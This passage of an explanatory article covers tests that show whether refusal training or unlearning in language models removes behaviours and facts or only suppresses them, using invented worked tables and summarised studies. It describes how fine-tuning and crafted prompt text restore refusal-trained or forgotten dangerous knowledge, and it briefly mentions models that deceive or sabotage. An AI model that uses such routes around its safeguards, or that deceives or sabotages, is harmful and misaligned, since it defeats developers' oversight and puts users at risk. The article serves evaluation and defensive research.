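Compliance stays at 91 per cent after irrelevant training, so training on refusals caused the fall to 1 per cent. In the task with tools, compliance rises by 23 percentage points in the refusal-trained model and 3 in the reference model, so the renewal effect is 20 points. The difference between the two models' rises is 49 points after harmless fine-tuning and 53 after retraining on fake reviews.

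The reference model matters most for the fake reviews. Training any model to write them probably makes it more likely to deceive in general, and here it raises the reference model's rate from 1 to 35 per cent. Without the reference model, a tester would attribute the whole rise in the refusal-trained model to the behaviour it had learned earlier.

The refusal-trained model also needs only 15 steps to reach 80 per cent compliance, compared with 60 for the reference, a saving of 75 per cent. It learns a harmless new format no faster than the reference, so its advantage is specific to compliance. All the tests indicate that refusal training has suppressed the old readiness to comply and that much of it survives.

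The bottom row doesn't affect that conclusion, because the reference answers questions about phishing equally well. If the refusal-trained model had matched the reference in every other row, the developer could reasonably have concluded that the old disposition was gone, even though the model could still answer 77 per cent of those questions.

### A worked example for unlearning

Now suppose a model learned 400 facts about an imaginary company in pretraining, and its developer tries to make it unlearn them. The questions have no answer options, so guessing rarely succeeds. In the partial retraining, the tester reteaches half of the facts and tests the model on the other half, then swaps the halves on a fresh copy of the unlearned model so that every fact gets tested. The numbers in the table are invented too, and are percentages of correct answers unless labelled otherwise.

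| Test | Original | Unlearned | Never-trained | Irrelevant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions in English | 90 | 2 | 1 | 89 |
| The same questions in Spanish | 84 | 9 | 1 | 83 |
| After training on web text | 87 | 30 | 1 | 86 |
| After retraining on the other half of the facts | 91 | 38 | 3 | 90 |
| Probe choosing among ten possible answers | 85 | 41 | 11 | 84 |
| Average steps to relearn one fact | 0 | 92 | 117 | 0 |
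| Average steps to learn an unrelated new fact | 118 | 119 | 118 | 118 |

The unlearned model recovers more than the reference but much less than the original. After partial retraining, the recovery rate, corrected for what the reference gained, is

(38 − 3)/(91 − 3) = 35/88

or about 40 per cent. This could mean that the unlearning removed most of the facts and left the rest. It could also mean that all the facts survive in a weakened form, or that the tests are too feeble to bring more of them back.

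The tester can separate these explanations by checking which facts return. After the web text, 120 facts come back, and after the partial retraining 152 do. If 114 facts appear in both lists, the overlap is far larger than the 46 or so expected from two unrelated lists. If unlearning had weakened every fact equally, the lists would probably overlap much less.

Some facts may be easier to recover than others, so the tester also compares the number of steps needed to relearn each fact with the number the reference needs. Suppose the 158 facts that came back in at least one of these two tests take 50 steps each to relearn, while the reference needs 110. The other 242 take 120 steps each, and the reference needs 122. Savings are then 55 per cent for the facts that came back and about 2 per cent for the rest.

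Finally, suppose the tester taught the model 50 more facts before the unlearning and hid them, and partial retraining brings back 47. The tests can then recover hidden facts, at least those hidden in that way. Together, these results support partial removal, with roughly 158 facts surviving and no sign of the other 242. The unlearning might still have hidden those 242 in a way that the planted facts don't represent.

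### Working without a reference or without the weights

When retraining is impossible, a tester can compare the forgotten facts with newly invented facts of the same type. Yang and Yeung tested this idea on models from five families. For each fact, they took the unlearned model's surprise at the right answer, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, and subtracted the base model's surprise:

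Δ = surprise in the unlearned model − surprise in the base model

The base model had learned neither the forgotten facts nor the new ones. If Δ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for the new ones, the unlearned model still assigns too much probability to the forgotten answers, so it has kept some of what it learned.

The comparison needs enough new facts, which take almost no effort to invent. With four forgotten facts and four new ones, there are 70 ways to divide the eight into two groups, so even the most extreme ranking has a probability of 1/70, or 0.014, by chance. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 unlearned models at once, which required a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. They therefore used 16 new facts, which gives 4,845 possible divisions and a smallest probability of about 0.0002.

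In all 45 cases of a final check, this test rejected the model that retained the facts, and in 44 it accepted the retrained reference. The test also had to include wordings not used in training, because unlearned models that closely matched the reference on the training wordings still gave the right answers too high a probability in other wordings, by an average of 2.82 nats.

Passing the test doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the score of every answer they were meant to forget, which left all the knowledge in place. These models still passed the full set of output checks, including a comparison with the reference, in 12 of the 45 cases. Retraining would immediately reveal that they still had the knowledge.

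The test also fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it retains. In TOFU, the facts about invented authors follow such regular patterns that even the retrained model assigns fairly high probability to many of the answers. The newly written questions were much harder, so the test rejected all 16 unlearned models in every repetition. Yang and Yeung recommend reporting such cases as undecided.

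If a company offers its model only as an online service, an outside tester can change prompts and perhaps see answer probabilities. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which makes the retraining tests possible, though the company may filter the data or train only a small add-on. Ren and colleagues mention another sign of suppression that testers can look for using prompts alone. When testers put a question about the forgotten subject beside an ordinary one, models unlearned by gradient ascent often failed to answer the ordinary one too. Such a model must still recognise the forgotten subject, though it may no longer know the answer.

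An outsider who cannot train the model can conclude from a negative result only that the behaviour did not return under the prompts tried. The company can run all the tests itself and let an independent evaluator check them.

### When the tests disagree

Kaleem's main experiment measured which tests can detect knowledge that is certainly present. Some models learned the birth cities and then unlearned them with their lower layers frozen, so the facts remained in those layers even if the models stopped stating them. Kaleem compared these models with ones that had never learned the facts. A test scored 0.5 if it couldn't distinguish the two groups and 1 if it separated them perfectly. Ordinary and reworded questions scored between 0.51 and 0.58, while probes, the logit lens and partial retraining scored between 0.65 and 1.

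The successful tests then disagreed about real unlearning methods. In the model Qwen3, RMU lowered the probe score to about 0.5, as if the facts were gone, but the partial retraining score was 0.82. RMU had removed the form of the knowledge that a probe can read, but evidently not everything. The tests disagreed in a similar way about negative preference optimization, but its retraining scores in Qwen3 were only 0.58 to 0.61. That result is much weaker, because with 48 people in each comparison, chance alone could shift such a score by about 0.06.

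One measure, the probability given to the forgotten cities, distinguished every unlearned model from the never-taught model. It was far lower in the unlearned models. In GPT-2, the average log-probability was −9 nats in the never-taught model and −33 and −36 in two models unlearned with negative preference optimization. A model never taught about a person has had no training that would specifically lower the probability of that person's real birthplace.

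Kaleem recommends always reporting this comparison, which takes little effort. It shows that training made the answer less likely, but not that the knowledge survives, because answers about people whom no model had learned also became less likely. Yang and Yeung's gap of 2.82 nats, which Kaleem regards as the same effect, runs in the opposite direction, since their unlearned models assigned too much probability to the forgotten answers. A departure from the reference in either direction means the model doesn't match one that never learned the facts.

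*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends judging internal differences the same way, by whether the gap between the unlearned and retrained models looks random or structured. The table is meant for testers who have compared every result with the reference.

| Pattern | After refusal training | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the subject but complies no more than the reference in any test | Evidence that the disposition has gone | Failure, if the reference lacks the knowledge |
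| The behaviour returns in a changed context | The disposition survives, and refusals depend on the context | The knowledge survives |
| It returns only after unrelated training | The disposition survives, and the refusals are easy to weaken | The knowledge survives |
| It returns equally in the treated model and the reference | The test taught compliance | The test taught the answers, or they leaked |
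| Only relearning is faster, and new material is no faster | Some of the disposition survives | Something specific to the material survives |
| A probe finds nothing, but relearning is faster | The probe missed what survives | The probe missed what survives |
| The same facts return in several tests, and the rest match the reference | Does not apply directly; compare kinds of request instead | Partial removal |
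| Nothing returns, and deliberately hidden learning doesn't return either | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Nothing returns, hidden learning does, and relearning matches the reference | Best available evidence of removal | Best available evidence of removal |

### Is suppression enough?

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for a commercial product, provided the model doesn't reproduce the forbidden material "under expected usage conditions". They still want removal to remain a central aim of research. The case for accepting suppression is strongest when people can use a model only through its developer's service. Users can't retrain the model or alter its activations, and the developer can watch for attacks, block accounts and repair the model. The repair may require few examples, since Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only ten.

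Refusing can also be better than forgetting. Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal, acknowledge that a model without the relevant data may invent a plausible wrong answer. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that they haven't been given an answer. Removal can also erase useful knowledge, because much of the chemistry needed to make weapons has ordinary uses.

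People who want removal reply that nobody can list the expected conditions. Dubiński and colleagues found that models that pass the usual checks can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their original training data. Ren and colleagues cite an attack that recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge through prompts alone, by adding specially chosen text to the questions. A model that refuses 99.9 per cent of a million harmful requests also still answers 1,000.

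Their case is strongest for open weights, which anyone can download and retrain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks methods by the attackers they can withstand. In its ranking, suppression should hold against people who can only send ordinary prompts, but only true forgetting should hold against people who have the weights. Guo and colleagues' 100 harmless examples show that a user may not need to intend harm. Once someone publishes a copy without the safeguards, the developer can't recall it.

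Defenders of suppression can answer that no one has shown how to remove a broad area of knowledge from a large trained model without damaging it, so demanding removal may amount to demanding that the model not be released. Removal would also be an incomplete defence, because someone with the weights can teach the model the material again. Developers can instead make suppression harder to undo. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a LoRA add-on, 100 harmless examples produced 24.5 per cent unsafe answers instead of 85.7 per cent. But with 5,000 examples the figure was 58.8 per cent, and the developer of an open model can't choose how other people fine-tune it.

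The other side can accept that complete removal is rare and still insist on the comparison with a never-trained model. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted retraining for much longer than models with safeguards added later. When a developer releases a model's weights, the extra retraining an attacker needs is most of the protection the developer can offer. A developer legally required to delete someone's data also has a reason to seek removal that is unrelated to attackers.

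Much of this disagreement depends on who can change the weights and how much harm a single failure could do. Good suppression with monitoring could be enough for a closed model that might leak copyrighted text, but it seems very unlikely to be enough for an open-weight model that knows dangerous biology. Keeping the weights closed gives less protection against a model's own tendency to deceive or sabotage, because that tendency can appear without an attacker. An unfamiliar task in the model's ordinary work might trigger it, and the developer may not have thought to test that task.
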